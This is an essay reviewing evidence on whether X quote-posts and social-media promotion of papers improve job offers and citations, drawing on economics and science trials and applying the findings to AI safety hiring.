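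The team contacted 2,714 candidates, and 590 of them wrote a post about their paper. The account posted all 590, but the experiment covers only the 519 candidates whose papers were already online. The university's press release, *Can a tweet become a job offer?* (Hindi, 2026), wrongly implies that the team randomised all 590. The following May, 417 of the 519 reported the results of their job search, and the main estimates for jobs use 394 of them.

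A random draw selected slightly under half of the 519 papers for a quote-post. Women, ethnic minorities and LGBTQ+ candidates had a higher chance of selection, and the analysis corrects for this. A program compared abstracts to pair each selected paper with an economist who worked on similar questions. The economists received a neutrally worded template, which they could change, and posted 88 percent of their assigned papers.

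The last column of the table gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Average without a quote-post | Difference with one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the post | 899 | +3,970 | 2,940 to 5,000 |
| Interviews | 16.6 | +1.2 | −1.0 to 3.5 |
| Flyouts | 5.4 | +1.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Flyouts for tenure-track jobs | 3.3 | +0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| Job offers | 3.0 | +0.4 | −0.05 to 0.9 |

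Views rose by 441 percent, and candidates got about a fifth more flyouts, a large gain for something that took a senior economist a minute or two. The increase in flyouts was about as large as the one associated with having a paper published or under revision, and half as large as the one associated with a PhD from a top-30 institution.

The flyout result is fairly fragile, though. The interval almost reaches zero, and the gain in flyouts for tenure-track jobs, which most candidates wanted, isn't statistically significant. Candidates with a quote-post were also 4 percentage points more likely to answer the final survey. That gap could be chance, but if the extra respondents mostly had good news, they would inflate the result. When Qiu and colleagues allowed for the worst case, they could no longer rule out zero effect on flyouts. However, Chen (2022) had registered interviews, flyouts and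 offers as the main outcomes in *Social Media Exposure and Job Outcomes* before the quote-posts began, so the team didn't pick flyouts afterwards because they looked good.

The interview result doesn't settle whether quote-posts help at that stage, because the data are compatible with both no effect and a gain of a fifth, the same gain as for flyouts. Qiu and colleagues suspect that they started too late, since employers sent interview invitations unusually early that year.

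Women with a quote-post received 0.9 more job offers than women without one, who averaged 3. Other candidates had no significant gain. The result for women is encouraging, but it rests on roughly 120 women, and finding a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. The experiment found no special benefit for underrepresented groups taken together.

By the final survey, 92 percent of candidates in both groups had a job, and the groups did not differ significantly in salary or satisfaction. So the quote-posts may have given candidates more choice, but there is no sign that they got more people into work. With so few candidates left without a job, there was little room for an increase.

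### Why a neutral quote-post might help

Rousseau (2026), in *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, argues that a quote-post shows recruiters whose research a candidate's work resembles. A department that wants someone like Professor X can then spot a match in seconds, when it might otherwise have to search hundreds of applications. Economist Writing Every Day's *Academic economists are overcommitted* (2024) explains it more bluntly, saying that hiring committees don't have time to read the papers.

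If that's right, who shares a paper should matter more than how many people see it, and the results are consistent with that. Candidates paired with highly cited economists received 2.1 more flyouts than those paired with less-cited ones. Candidates paired with economists who had fewer followers did better than those paired with the most-followed economists. Enthusiastic wording made little difference. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main one because the team paired people by research topic, not at random. Highly cited economists may work on topics with more job openings.

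This suggests that someone in AI safety benefits more from a quote-post by a respected researcher in their subfield than from one by a popular account that posts on many topics.

### How far the result applies to AI safety

The experiment tested the effect of an endorsement from a senior person. It didn't test the effect of having an account, posting every day, or posting at all, since the team's account also posted the papers of everyone in the comparison group. About 30 percent of the candidates had no X account of their own. Those with one got 2.9 more interviews than similar candidates without one, but accounts weren't randomly assigned, so selection could explain this difference too.

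A randomised trial of LinkedIn training comes somewhat closer to testing the value of a profile. Among job seekers on a training programme, 77 percent of those who also learned to use LinkedIn had a job when the programme ended, compared with 70 percent of those who didn't. But the lessons covered getting a public recommendation from a training manager, as well as making connections and applying for jobs, and the participants weren't researchers choosing between posting and running experiments.

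Another limitation is that the team arranged the quote-posts. A student on X has to get a senior researcher to notice their work and think it worth sharing, which is the hardest step for a newcomer. The experiment therefore measures how much a quote-post helps but not how likely a student is to get one.

AI safety employers are as short of time as economics departments, so a quote-post could plausibly help a candidate pass the first screen, though not an anonymous work test.

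The timing of hiring also differs. Almost all the activity around the economists' posts came in December 2022, when departments were choosing which candidates to see. AI safety organisations hire throughout the year, often for one position at a time, so a quote-post in March may do little for an application in October unless the hiring manager remembers it.

The candidates also had a finished paper, and most had a strong academic record. Those from top-30 institutions seem to have gained the most from the quote-posts, so X may not make up for a lack of credentials. X has changed its ranking system several times since then, and nobody has repeated the experiment with AI researchers.

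A quote-post would probably help a candidate less in AI safety than in economics, where quote-posted candidates got a fifth more flyouts. The economists' quote-posts came from people in the right subfield during the weeks when employers were making decisions, and a newcomer can rarely arrange either.

### Whether one candidate's gain is another's loss

When the first version of the paper came out in 2024, some economists objected that the experiment was unfair. If the number of jobs is fixed, helping randomly chosen candidates hurts other candidates, including those who never agreed to take part.

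In their working paper *Social Media and Job Market Success* (2024), Qiu, Chen and colleagues argued that displacement was unlikely because 92 percent of each group had accepted a job. This isn't very convincing, because candidates in the comparison group could have lost better jobs and taken worse ones, and people outside the experiment could have lost out without appearing in the data. The equal job rates are also just as much evidence that the quote-posts didn't get a job for anyone who would otherwise have gone without one.

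The published paper has a better argument, which is that information about who fits where could fill some jobs that now stay empty. Every year, some economics departments fail to fill their positions while qualified candidates are still looking, partly because the departments used their interviews on people who were never going to come. Rousseau adds that this could still work if every candidate had a quote-post. Candidates would lose the boost from being one of the few people promoted, but recruiters would still learn whose work resembles whose.

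This argument applies less well to AI safety. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new researchers in the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that organisations are short of senior people who can supervise juniors, and that this makes them extremely selective. If an organisation can supervise only two new people, a better-known applicant mostly takes a place from someone else. The organisation may still end up with a better match, and a researcher who gets a grant for a new project doesn't take anyone's place. But for junior jobs, the personal benefit of being visible is probably much larger than the benefit to the field.

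### Whether promotion brings research more attention

Posting could also help a career more slowly, by getting people to read and cite someone's papers. Experiments have found little evidence that a single post makes much difference.

*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that eleven life scientists ran on their own Twitter accounts, which had between about 4,000 and 48,000 followers. Each scientist chose a journal. Once a month, a coordinator picked five new articles from it at random, and the scientist posted about one of them in their usual style. After ten rounds, they had promoted 110 articles and left the other 440 alone.

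The promoted articles got 3.9 times as many downloads as the others on the day of the post and 2.6 times as many the day after. The gap then shrank. Three years later, the promoted articles had 7 percent more citations in one database and 12 percent more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was too small to detect effects of this size. They would have needed at least 330 promoted articles to confirm a 12 percent difference and 770 to confirm a 7 percent difference, so the effect on citations could be zero or a modest gain.

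Other trials have been similarly discouraging. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, one post from a journal's account made no significant difference to citations, page visits or downloads across 177 articles. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* describes a trial of 162 articles in which promotion raised a score for online attention but not the number of people who saved or cited the article.

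The evidence from machine learning looks far more favourable at first. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied more than 8,000 papers shared by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, the two accounts Ethan Perez recommends for finding papers. They matched each paper with one that neither account had shared, from the same year and venue, on a similar topic, and with a similar number of about equally well-known authors. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

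AK and Komatsuzaki choose which papers to share, and presumably they choose ones that look exciting. Matching can't correct for this, because it can only remove recorded differences and no database records how exciting a paper is. In one pair, the shared paper measures how much of their training data language models memorise, which matters for privacy and copyright. The other paper is about how much altered copies of existing examples are worth as extra training data. The first could easily have attracted more citations even if Komatsuzaki hadn't shared it.

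Weissburg and colleagues tried to deal with this by using peer reviewers' scores, which they found for 939 pairs. The shared papers scored no better than their partners. Using the scores to adjust for differences in quality that the matching had missed made the estimated effect smaller but didn't eliminate it. But reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is sound and new, so a paper with average scores can still be the one people in the field most want to talk about.

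Random selection avoids this problem, because exciting papers are as likely to land in one group as in the other. That is probably the main reason the matched comparison found roughly two to three times as many citations while the randomised experiment found only 7 to 12 percent more. But some of the gap may be real, and AK sharing a machine learning paper could well raise its citations more than a fish biologist's post does for a paper in their field. Machine learning moves faster than ecology, and many of AK's followers write papers that could cite the ones he shares, whereas scientists with more than 10,000 followers usually have about as many followers from the general public as from science.

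Data on US law professors provide some evidence about having an account, rather than getting a single post. Professors who joined X received about 22 percent more citations a year than a comparison group built to resemble them, and the gain was larger for those who often posted about their own work. Again, joining was not randomly assigned. Citations to articles they had published before joining fell, which fits better with people tending to join when their research is improving than with the account bringing readers to all their work.

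Citations also arrive too late to help most people looking for a first job, so early clicks might matter more. Branch and colleagues' posts had about 3,000 views each, but only 18 clicks through to the article on average. Eighteen readers could be enough if one of them is hiring, but none of these studies recorded who the readers were.

### What people who hire say

People who run hiring rounds have their own biases, but they can see which applicants succeed, including those who never write about it.

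One researcher was turned down for several AI safety jobs in 2022, then started Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. After conducting 70 to 100 interviews there in 2023, they concluded that hiring in the field is mostly meritocratic. Whenever they learned who had been hired instead of them, they thought the employer had chosen well. They advise people to get good at the core skill of the job, and warn against joining lots of projects just to be visible.

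The same person doesn't credit X with bringing them opportunities, but says that organisations had contacted them several times about jobs or projects, and that almost all of these messages mentioned one of their public blog posts. So their public work did lead to opportunities, because it let strangers judge what they could do.

Someone who has just designed a hiring process has reasons to believe that it works, and interviewers never find out how the people they screened out would have done. A mentor who selects applicants for the MATS fellowship disagreed about the first stage. In the mentor's experience, screening CVs is very noisy and favours people with familiar credentials. The mentor finds that a ten-hour work task gives a far better picture, and accepts many people who look mediocre on paper. Visibility could therefore help most at the CV stage.

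Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the research institute Ai2, gives visibility more weight. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* (January 2026), he agrees with the saying that one tweet can be enough to show someone is a genius. He also thinks one excellent blog post can show real understanding, and that one post of low-quality AI-written text will ruin an application. He notes that some companies hire heavily from X, while others look in communities built around programming or speed competitions for training small models.

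Lambert describes two people he recently helped hire at Ai2 who didn't come through the careers page. He knew of one through their blog posts and online reputation. The other sent him an excellent cold email, and had written blog posts on topics he was working on and useful open-source code. Both had produced substantial writing, which seems to have mattered more than where Lambert found it. However, he is discussing AI jobs in general, and Ai2 is not an AI safety organisation.

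He says that people who work in public benefit because others "often overestimate your technical abilities and output", which fits badly with the idea that hiring is purely meritocratic. This should worry employers, but it is one of the better arguments for applicants to be visible, though the advantage may not last beyond the first work test.

Yi Tay, a former Google researcher, disagreed with parts of Lambert's post. According to a second-hand summary, BestHub's *Why Senior AI Talent Is Becoming Hotter Than Ever*, he thinks visibility matters less than doing important research. He may well be right, but he is also one of the five authors whose papers Komatsuzaki shared most often, with 26 in Weissburg and colleagues' data. A newcomer whose papers nobody shares can't count on good research being noticed so easily.
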